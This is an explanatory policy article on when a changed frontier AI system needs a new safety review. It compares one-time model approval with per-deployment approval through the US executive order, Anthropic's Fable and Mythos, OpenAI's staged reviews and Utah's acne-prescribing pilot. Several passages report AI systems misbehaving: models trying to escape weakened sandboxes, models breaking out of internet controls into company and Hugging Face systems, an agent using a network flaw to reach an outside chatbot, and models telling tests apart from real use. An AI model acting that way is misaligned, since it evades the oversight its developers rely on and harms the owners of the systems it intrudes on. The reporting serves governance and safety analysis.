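# Approving a frontier AI model once or approving each deployment: when a changed system should be reviewed again

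## What a release decision approves: models, systems and deployments

A release gate is a safety review that an artificial intelligence (AI) system must pass before its developer puts it into use. Reviewers test what the system can do, check the measures meant to limit harm, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These reviews matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The skills that let a model debug a company's software may also let it find ways to break into other people's software.

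Developers usually change a frontier model after it is approved. They train it further, connect it to new tools and sell it to new kinds of customer, and after each step someone has to decide whether the earlier review still applies. That depends partly on what the review approved, which could be a set of trained weights, a working product or one particular use of that product.

### How developers make and change a frontier model

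A model consists of weights, a large collection of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The weights start out random. In the first large training run, a computer feeds the model huge amounts of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights a little after each error. Engineers measure the size of the run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Lawmakers often use the total to decide which models a rule covers. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Union currently places its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

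The first training run produces a model that continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. Post-training covers all the changes the developer makes to the weights after that. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Developers also use this stage to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer.

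On its own, a model only turns one piece of text into another. The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it act. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and includes the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every conversation), tools, memory, and loops that feed the model's output back to it until a task is finished. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives internet access, file management and software that queries the model repeatedly as examples of scaffolding.

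Safeguards are harder to place because they sit in several layers. Refusal training changes the model's weights. Filters that scan questions and answers usually run as separate programs on the developer's servers, while paperwork and identity checks limit who may open an account. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less harm. But a safety finding about the whole arrangement then depends on every layer staying roughly as the reviewers found it.

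A system is a model together with its scaffold and safeguards. A deployment makes a system available to a given group of users under given conditions, inside or outside the company. Internal use has become more important to safety reviewers. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a review held only at public release comes too late for some of them.

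### Six changes to one model

Suppose a company trains a model called Larch and fully assesses it before offering it as a chat assistant. The assistant has a standard system prompt and no tools, uses a modest amount of computation for each answer, and runs on the company's own servers with filters on all traffic. The reviewers conclude that Larch can explain how attackers break into a network but cannot carry out an attack. They also conclude that its refusals and filters together stop nearly every request for help with biological weapons, and that the company can detect users who get around these safeguards and close their accounts.

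Over the following year six things happen to Larch.

| Change | What changes | Earlier finding that it could upset |
|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt | Scaffold | How often Larch refuses, which reviewers measured under the old instructions |
| A fine-tune on medical records | Weights | Both refusals and capabilities; patient privacy becomes a new risk |
| Web and code tools | Scaffold | The conclusion that Larch cannot carry out an attack |
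| Ten times more computation per answer | How the system runs the model | Every capability score from the smaller allowance |
| A filter removed for vetted users | Safeguards and audience | How much dangerous help gets through, for that group |
| Publication of the weights | Deployment | Filtering, monitoring and the power to cut off a user |

The new system prompt is a few paragraphs of text. Most such edits are harmless, but one that tells Larch to stay in character as an amoral novelist may lower its refusal rate. Prompts also affect what a model can do. Testers call drawing out a model's full capabilities "elicitation", and the AI Security Institute lists prompt design among its methods for doing so. If Larch's reviewers tried only the standard prompt, a better one could reveal skills they missed.

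The medical fine-tune is harder to reason about because a model's skills and its tendency to refuse requests depend on the same weights. Training on clinical notes can change both, and nobody can tell which behaviours have changed by inspecting the new weights. After this training, Larch might also repeat one patient's details to another, a hazard the first review had no reason to look for. If a hospital does the fine-tuning itself, it becomes a downstream modifier, a party that changes a model someone else developed. It may have no access to the original test results or to the people who understood them.

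Tools and extra computation don't change the weights, so a rule based only on weights would miss them. With a browser and the ability to run code, Larch can try one step of an attack, read the error message and try again. It also reads web pages written by strangers, some of whom may have planted instructions for it. The AI Security Institute lists new tools, fine-tuning for a specific domain and longer context windows (how much text a model can take in at once) as reasons to test a system again after release. Extra computation lets the model work through more steps or make several attempts before it replies. If Larch was tested with a tenth of the computation it now has, its score describes a weaker system than the one customers are using. A legal threshold based on training FLOP would not capture this difference, because the extra computation isn't used for training.

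When the company removes a filter for vetted users, Larch's abilities stay the same, but a different group of people gains access to them. The original review measured how often the filters stopped a dangerous request. For the vetted group, safety now depends on how well the company checks identities and protects accounts from theft. The change may be sensible, since security researchers have good reasons to ask questions that a filter blocks, but the company needs new evidence to justify it.

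Publishing Larch's weights undoes more of the review than anything else in the table, even though the weights themselves stay the same. Filters on the company's servers don't apply to copies on other people's machines. Anyone who downloads the weights can write a new prompt, fine-tune away the refusals, attach tools and use as much computation as they can pay for, and the company cannot take the copies back. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, makes a milder version of this point in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). It says that a safeguard's suitability and effectiveness may vary with how a developer offers the model, whether as open weights or through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

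### What a gate can approve, and who does the approving

If an approval covers the weights, Larch counts as the same thing wherever it runs, and only the medical fine-tune, of the six changes, would end the approval. If an approval covers a system, each of the first five changes requires a new decision. Such an approval cannot sensibly cover published weights, because people who download them receive the model without the filters. If an approval covers a deployment, it also depends on the audience and the conditions of use, so the company would need a new decision even to offer the unchanged assistant to primary schools.

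Per-model authorisation covers a model and its later uses with one approval. Per-deployment authorisation requires a separate approval for each new use, audience or set of conditions. Under either, somebody must decide which changes are material modifications, meaning changes large enough that the earlier approval no longer holds. A trigger is a condition that sends the system back for review.

Legal scholars also disagree about what a statute should regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that some favour rules for models and others favour rules for uses, and argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers instead. Their proposal would settle who has legal duties, but a developer would still have to choose whether each release decision approves a model, a system or a deployment.

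The approver can be the developer or a state. A company that decides to release its own model is authorising it, and most frontier models go through no other authorisation. The developer has the weights, the test results and the engineers, but it also stands to gain or lose money from the decision. A state has less at stake commercially but depends on the developer for access. Outside testers can inform either one, though the AI Security Institute considers the science of evaluation still too young for them to certify a system as safe.

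### The gates that exist in December 2026

Developers run most of the release reviews now in operation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the company policies it studied set capability thresholds, commit the company to test for them, and call for tighter security and deployment safeguards as a model approaches them. According to CSET, European Union law requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code implements this duty through a review before each release or significant update. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law leaves companies to design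 their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the means to check. The US federal government offers a voluntary scheme in which developers can give it access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

None of these is a general licence for frontier models, and no country appears to issue one. The executive order behind the US scheme, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Practice is less clear. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI first launched its GPT-5.6 model as a limited preview at the government's request, and the administration later gave a "green light" for the broad launch.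 A company that waits for a green light is behaving much as it would under a licensing scheme, despite the order's wording. The details of the federal framework were still unpublished in October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*.

Some people in Washington want to give the government explicit power to block a model's release. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting before release, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a draft bill, not yet law, that would give the government a veto. Britain's AI Security Institute has experience testing models but no such authority. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill.

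China comes closest to requiring state approval before release. Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file with the national regulator if the service has its own model, or register with a local office if it calls a model that has already been filed. The authorities can take down public services that skip the filing, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by the end of October. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives totals of 796 and 481 eight months earlier, so registrations, the lighter procedure, roughly doubled while filings grew by just over half.

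Under the two procedures, the weights and the application are reviewed separately. In *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, a consultancy's advice to foreign companies, Sabio (2026) expects a product with fine-tuned weights to need the full filing, while one that puts new prompts or a new workflow around an unchanged model usually needs only registration. The scheme applies to services that reach the public, however capable the model, rather than to frontier models specifically. The registered applications include a dictionary and a household-appliance maker's assistant. On Sabio's reading, services used only by a company's own staff generally fall outside the scheme, so a developer could run its most capable model internally without filing or registering it.

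### Evidence about one configuration

Whoever decides on release, the evidence comes from tests on a particular combination of weights, scaffold, safeguards and users. Safety engineers make that limit explicit when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the scope within which the argument holds as a required part of a safety case. The finding that Larch could not carry out an attack applied only to Larch without tools and with a small allowance of computation, even if nobody wrote that scope down.

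Even within the scope of an evaluation, a pass is weaker evidence than it appears. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its testers are a long way from being able to claim that they can get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative. Findings can also become outdated without any change by the developer, because someone else may publish a better agent framework or a new way around the safeguards. The AI Security Institute treats both as reasons to test again.

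An approval rests on evidence about one configuration, but configurations keep changing, sometimes weekly and sometimes through the work of people outside the developer's organization. A full assessment after every edit would stop releases, while an approval that never expired would soon describe a system that no one was using. The question is what a release decision should approve and which later changes should require a new review.

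## Approving a model once or approving each deployment

Today's release procedures mix one-time approval of a model with approval of each deployment. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 comes closest to reviewing a model once. Anthropic, OpenAI and the state of Utah attach approval to something narrower, such as an audience, a stage of development or a single medical use. For each procedure, it helps to ask what the developer hands over, who decides, what the decision covers and what would end the approval.

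### The US order: one look before release

Executive Order 14409 deals mainly with the danger that an AI model may be very good at breaking into computers. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review for this danger. In the text published in the Federal Register, the review begins with a test, followed by a designation, a period of government access, and an early release to selected organisations.

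The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a typical cyber benchmark, the model has to find a flaw in a program or write code that exploits one. The agencies must keep the benchmarking process classified, although they may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Secrecy stops developers from training their models on the test tasks. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment that federal standards normally do.

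A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies. The developer starts the process voluntarily by asking the government whether a model still under development meets the definition.

The NSA's cyber threshold differs from the training-compute thresholds in most frontier AI laws. Later prompts or tools can't change how much compute was used to train a model, but a cyber score depends on the testers' effort and the scaffold as well as the model. Larch, for instance, might fall below the NSA's threshold without tools and above it once it could run code. The designation applies to the model, but the evidence for it comes from testing the model in a particular scaffold, and the order doesn't specify which scaffold testers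 should use.

Under the order, government access applies only to covered models and lasts at most 30 days, with no minimum. The length was disputed. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool. A separate part of the order directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Access widens in steps, from the government to the partners and then, if the developer wishes, to the public. But the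 order provides for only one period of government access, before the partners receive the model, and for no further review between then and the public release.

No one approves or refuses a model at the end of the 30 days. The government's only formal finding is whether the model is covered. The order doesn't ask developers to submit their safeguards, and it expressly rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, note that the order doesn't provide for a penalty for staying out. They add that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as a trusted partner, and they advise developers to allow for the access period when planning a release. The procedure is therefore closer to notice and inspection than to authorisation, though developers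 have commercial reasons to cooperate.

The government can still stop a model by other means. Before July 2026 it had used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, prompted the controls. The two models returned on 1 July, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier (a filter) in Fable 5 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. A benchmark of cyber skill doesn't measure how well safeguards work, so a model could go through every step of the June order and still have the fault that led the government to act.

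### Whether an updated model goes back to the government

The order has no clause on updated versions and sets no expiry date for a designation. The voluntary framework that the agencies had to design could cover both points. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the framework was final, but the White House official who confirmed this did not describe its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The details were still unpublished in October, so people outside the companies and agencies involved cannot tell how the framework treats updates.

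The order invites developers to ask about "model(s) under development", which can be read in two ways. A new version is under development until its release, so a developer could reasonably treat every version as a new case. But a developer could also say that an update to a model the government has already examined is the same model with improvements. The order doesn't define "model" precisely enough to settle which reading is right, so review could happen once per product line or several times a year.

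The gap matters most for a model that scored just below the threshold. Its developer doesn't know where the threshold is and may have no reason to return for another review, but fine-tuning the model on security data or giving it a better agent framework could take it over. If the NSA has already designated a model as covered, an update that makes it better at hacking doesn't change its status, and the government at least knows to watch the product line.

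The stricter reading also has a practical difficulty. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back on 1 July, and Anthropic had released versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both by 9 November, 131 days later. If the government had used its full 30 days for each new version, it would have been holding an unreleased Anthropic model for 60 of those days, nearly half the time. A shorter check for minor versions would reduce the delay, but the government would first need a way to tell a minor version from a major one.

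*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who say the framework exempts open-weight models. As context, the article notes that open models don't yet match the capabilities of the top US ones. The exemption would still be odd as a general rule, because a developer cannot take back published weights. If it works as these people describe, how a developer releases a model determines whether the review applies, so the procedure would be less purely per-model than it appears in the order.

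### Fable and Mythos: one model for two audiences

Anthropic's two most capable products show what it means to approve deployments of a single model separately. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that Mythos comes without those safeguards and that only authorised organisations can use it.

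An approval that covered only the underlying model could not reflect this arrangement. If reviewers found that the model could help an expert build a dangerous pathogen, that finding would apply to both products and, on its own, would be a reason to release neither. The case for releasing Fable is that the filters stop such help from reaching the public. The case for releasing Mythos is that Anthropic knows who its customers are and has checked what they intend to do. Either case can fail while the other holds. A new jailbreak would weaken the case for Fable but have little bearing on Mythos, whose users have no such filters to get past. Someone who stole a customer's account would get around the checks on Mythos users, which would have little effect on the case for Fable.

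Some of the evidence still applies to both products. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), Mythos 5.2 tried to escape in about 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, according to Gangwar. This tendency probably comes from training rather than from a cyber or biology filter, so the result is also evidence about Fable. Anthropic can test the shared weights once and then examine each set of safeguards, rather than repeat every test for every audience, as long as someone records which findings depended on the filters.

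Anthropic decides whether to release the model in both cases. Outside testers take part by invitation, and an invitation to test one version doesn't guarantee one for the next. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute out of the tests before that release, for the first time. This would have breached a rule requiring outside testing of each new version, but no such rule applied, so the company was free to do it.

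Anthropic also approves customers for Mythos. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work and are then blocked less by the classifiers. Every level covers the company's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1 "and new models moving forward". So a security firm that qualified in October doesn't appear to need to qualify again when a stronger model is released.

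That is convenient for defenders, who would otherwise have to reapply every few months. It also means that the model can change after a firm is approved. Whether a firm is a safe customer depends partly on what it, or an attacker who got into its account, could do with the model, so a vetting process that was strict enough for one generation of models may be too loose for the next. Anthropic could review the entry requirements whenever it adds a model to the programme, which would be far less work than vetting every customer again.

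Safeguards also change after release. In August, Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The figure doesn't show how much dangerous help now gets through, because nearly all of the blocks removed may have been mistakes. Between the start of July and the second week of August, Fable 5 kept its name but returned with a new cyber classifier and then lost most of its biology blocks. A register of approved models would need only one entry for Fable 5, while a register of approved deployments would need a new entry for each change.

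The number of entries could become unmanageable. Gangwar reports that Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on a coding benchmark at its "XHigh" effort setting and matches Opus 5.5's 45.5% at "High". Effort controls how much work the model does on an answer. Fable 5.2 also has an optional fast mode, and customers can reach it through three large cloud companies or directly from Anthropic. Two effort settings, two speeds and four sales channels would make 16 combinations if customers could choose freely among them, and different system prompts would add more. Reviewing all 16 separately would be pointless, since most of them differ in ways that have little to do with safety. A per-deployment procedure therefore needs a rule for grouping deployments, which serves much the same purpose as the definition of "model" in a per-model procedure. One obvious rule is to test the highest effort setting and let the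 result cover the lower ones, although this works better for capabilities than for refusals, which may not rise and fall with effort.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several models in one document, including Mythos 5 and a system identified as "Model 2", and describes a separate review before a model goes into internal use. The report says that misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is less likely to cause catastrophic harm in external use than in use inside the company. If that is right, the public launch is the wrong time to look hardest for misalignment, though it is a sensible time to look for misuse.

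### OpenAI: a review at each widening of access

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, based on where the model runs and who can use it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to each new stage, and that the review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

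During research, the model is supposed to stay in a sandbox. OpenAI holds that alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, isn't yet reliable enough to prevent harm at this stage, so the company relies on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Research can also involve larger systems than customers get. 日本時事新聞 cites 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A launch review that tested one assistant in one chat window would provide little information about a group like that.

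OpenAI describes the move to staff use as a large change in risk. Employees use the model for ordinary work outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Before the move, OpenAI tests how well the model is aligned and how easily its monitors can follow what the model is doing. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of past work by the company's coding assistant to see how the new model behaves in the same situations. OpenAI also switches on the classifiers against cyber attacks and biological weapons, configured as they would be for the public.

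Releasing a model exposes it to more people and a wider range of tasks, and some of those people will try to misuse it. OpenAI runs further evaluations, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools, and publishes the results in a system card. For its most capable models, it brings in outside testers. It also reviews alerts from the period of staff use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. After launch, investigators look for patterns of misuse across many accounts, which tests before release cannot do.

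Each of these stages produces evidence that the stage before it could not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an example. During limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. If the earlier tests had been the only check before release, the same failures might have appeared first among customers.

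Events in July also showed the limits of reviewing a model only when its developer wants to sell it. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A review required only before public release would not have covered it, and the US order would have covered it only if OpenAI had chosen to ask about it.

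OpenAI has since argued for requiring approval even earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, it says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would separate the decision to continue training from any decision to deploy. The company says it is working towards full safety cases.

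The company itself is responsible for these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a deployment needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model that reaches the "High" level of danger needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it.

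The board committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" and that the committee had asked for more information on many other occasions. The two requests for delay suggest that the review isn't a formality, but they don't show how often the committee should have intervened. Everyone with a vote is also part of OpenAI's own structure.

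An incident can also end an approval early, at any stage. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began to look into it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two further barriers. Pausing the whole group rather than only the model that had misbehaved was reasonable, because the models shared the network with the flaw. A review can also end without a release, as Reuters reported of GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

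The stages still don't account for many changes. A model in staff use stays in the same stage when an engineer connects it to the payroll system. Customers can also go from using a model as a chat assistant to running hundreds of copies overnight without moving it to a new stage. OpenAI's other rules determine whether such changes lead to new tests, since the three-stage scheme by itself tracks only whether access has widened.

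### Utah: permission to treat acne

Utah bases its approval on the use instead of the technology. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the state allows an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, and it treats that as a separate permission for a different task and list of drugs.

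Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The system is trusted very little at first and more as its record gets longer, whereas most release gates put the strictest checks before the first use.

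Suppose the system makes a serious error with probability *p* for each patient, and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no serious error in *n* patients is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean record still leaves plausible, by the usual 95% standard. That rate is about 3%, or one patient in 34, after 100 patients, and about 0.6%, or one in 170, after 500. This may be acceptable for skin creams, but it would be a poor basis for letting a system prescribe drugs that can kill.

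The calculation also assumes that the same system treated all the patients. If Nolla replaced the underlying model after the 400th patient, the new one would have treated only 100 by the time the count reached 500. Even if it made no errors with those 100, its error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, five times the figure that the full count seems to support. Physicians would still move on to weekly samples, because the milestones are based on the total number of patients, regardless of which model treated them.

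The milestones don't require Nolla to report such a replacement, so any duty to do so would have to come from another term of the pilot. The change might not even be Nolla's decision. Small health companies often build on a model rented from a large developer, which can update or withdraw it on its own timetable. If the health company has no right to advance notice, it can't give the state any. A sensible condition would require the company to report a new model before using it to treat anyone, and to return to having physicians approve prescriptions for a new group of patients. The company could first run the new model on the old cases to see where its prescriptions differ from those that physicians had already accepted.

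The narrow permission still provides some protection when nobody reports a change. If other software enforces the list of permitted treatments, a new model could not prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, because patients take it by mouth and the list contains only topical treatments. The model could still do less serious harm by prescribing an acne cream that is unsuitable during pregnancy or by mistaking a more serious skin condition for acne. General-purpose assistants get less protection of this kind, because nobody can write a short list of everything they are allowed to do.

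### What reviewers see under each procedure

The four procedures fail in different places. In the table, "reopens" means that something in the procedure itself, or an event in its history so far, has caused the system to be reviewed again.

| Procedure | What reviewers see | What they can miss | What reopens the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | The cyber skills of a model before its release, measured on classified tasks | Weak safeguards; dangers outside cybersecurity; tools and updates added later; open-weight models, if the reported exemption holds | Nothing in the order; the framework was still unpublished in October |
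| Fable and Mythos | Each set of safeguards together with its audience | Old vetting of customers that no longer suits a stronger model; changes in how an approved customer uses it | A new version or a change of safeguards, at Anthropic's discretion; US export controls forced changes to Fable 5 |
| OpenAI's three stages | The model's behaviour as access widens, including alerts from staff use | New tools or heavier use within a stage | A move to the next stage, or an incident such as the one on 20 September |
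| Utah's acne pilot | Real prescriptions for real patients | A replaced model, unless another term requires notice; rare errors after weekly sampling begins | The milestones only loosen oversight, at the 100th and 500th patients |

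## Weighing repeated review against missed changes

All of these procedures let some changes through without a new review. That is often right, because reviews take staff and time and most changes are harmless. People who want frequent reviews and people who want few disagree about where the risk comes from and how much work a review takes.

### The case for reviewing each deployment

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email can be an ordinary note about an urgent deadline. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model isn't shown. To reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would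 have to stop it from writing any emails.

If they are right, a deployment can become more dangerous while its model stays the same. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card that because Fable 5, unlike Mythos 5, was generally available, "there are new pathways from which harm could arise". Safeguards change too, as Fable 5's did that summer. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in an AI newsletter, points out that any score measured with Fable 5's classifiers switched on describes a system that keeps changing.

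The same reasoning sometimes calls for less review. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a later restatement by jsnover, describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The system can do little harm, however clever the model inside it is. An engineer could replace that model without a long safety review, but connecting the new model to a bank account would need one.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, in any context. In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment. Fable and Mythos fit that view, since tests of their shared weights count for both products.

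The essay also gives little reason to run the same model tests more often. If a test of the model can't show whether someone will use an email for fraud, repeating it after every update won't help. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model, in tools such as email scanners. They think it is easier to spot misuse afterwards, from the many requests an account has made, than to build safety into the model. Their argument therefore supports reviewing the users and safeguards of each deployment, and monitoring for misuse after release.

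### The case for approving once

Industry groups argued strongly for fewer reviews in 2025, when they commented on drafts of the EU's voluntary code of practice for the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Microsoft sent the German government comments on the second and third drafts, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften...* (2026), an entry in Germany's public register of lobbying. In the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to six-monthly reports on whether developers were following their safety frameworks and whether their measures were adequate. It called these reports "not risk-based" and expected them to divert safety staff to "producing redundant documentation". It proposed that developers update a model's safety report only after a major shift in the model's risk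 profile.

Microsoft's April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, added that few outside experts can assess these risks and that the science of evaluation is young. It argued that compulsory outside assessment would use up limited resources without a clear benefit. Microsoft also wanted the code to cover only models and leave systems to other parts of the AI Act. That position conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since a review confined to the model would leave out much of what they think determines the risk.

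Trade associations made similar complaints. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic (2025) called the third draft's risk assessment and reporting duties "excessive and impractical". CCIA Europe, which lobbies for technology companies, complained to Euronews (2025) of "burdensome external risk assessments". CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) said the final code still imposed a disproportionate burden. The German internet industry association eco was more concerned about predictability. Its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) argued that fine-tuning should not generally count as a substantial modification, because many businesses adapt existing models and could unexpectedly take on a developer's duties.

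These groups represent companies that would pay for the reviews, so their estimates of the burden need checking. The policy researcher Miles Brundage checked them in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, estimating that a large company already managing its major risks would need at most one more programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer. The exception was a target for engineering hours spent on testing, which could have forced companies to nearly double their engineering staff. But his estimate covers compliance with the code as drafted, not the delay from holding back every update for several weeks, which is the more serious objection to repeated review.

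Brundage also agreed with the industry that inefficient paperwork could give safety a bad name inside companies and distract employees from more pressing problems. Readers already seem to treat system cards as routine. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the 319-page system card for those models, skips whatever had changed little since three earlier cards. Its September sequel, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, says that system cards "are now frequent" and focuses on what has changed. That is a sensible way to read them, but a reviewer who does this relies on the old findings for everything that looks unchanged.

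The September card did contain an important change. Anthropic now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. With only a single approval in June, it would have had no occasion to record this. But Anthropic had already discussed the change in its August *Risk Report*, so reviews on a fixed schedule would have been enough to record it.

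At least one large developer now supports more regulation than the 2025 comments might suggest. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability and backed California bills on independent assessment and standards for AI auditors.

### How long testing takes and how often models change

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published figures on how long outside testers had with each model. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it. Many developers publish no durations, so the figures may not be typical.

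| Model | Release | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR, 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR, about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR, 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR, three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AI Security Institute, access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR, two weeks |
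| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute, 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute, 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, 8 days |

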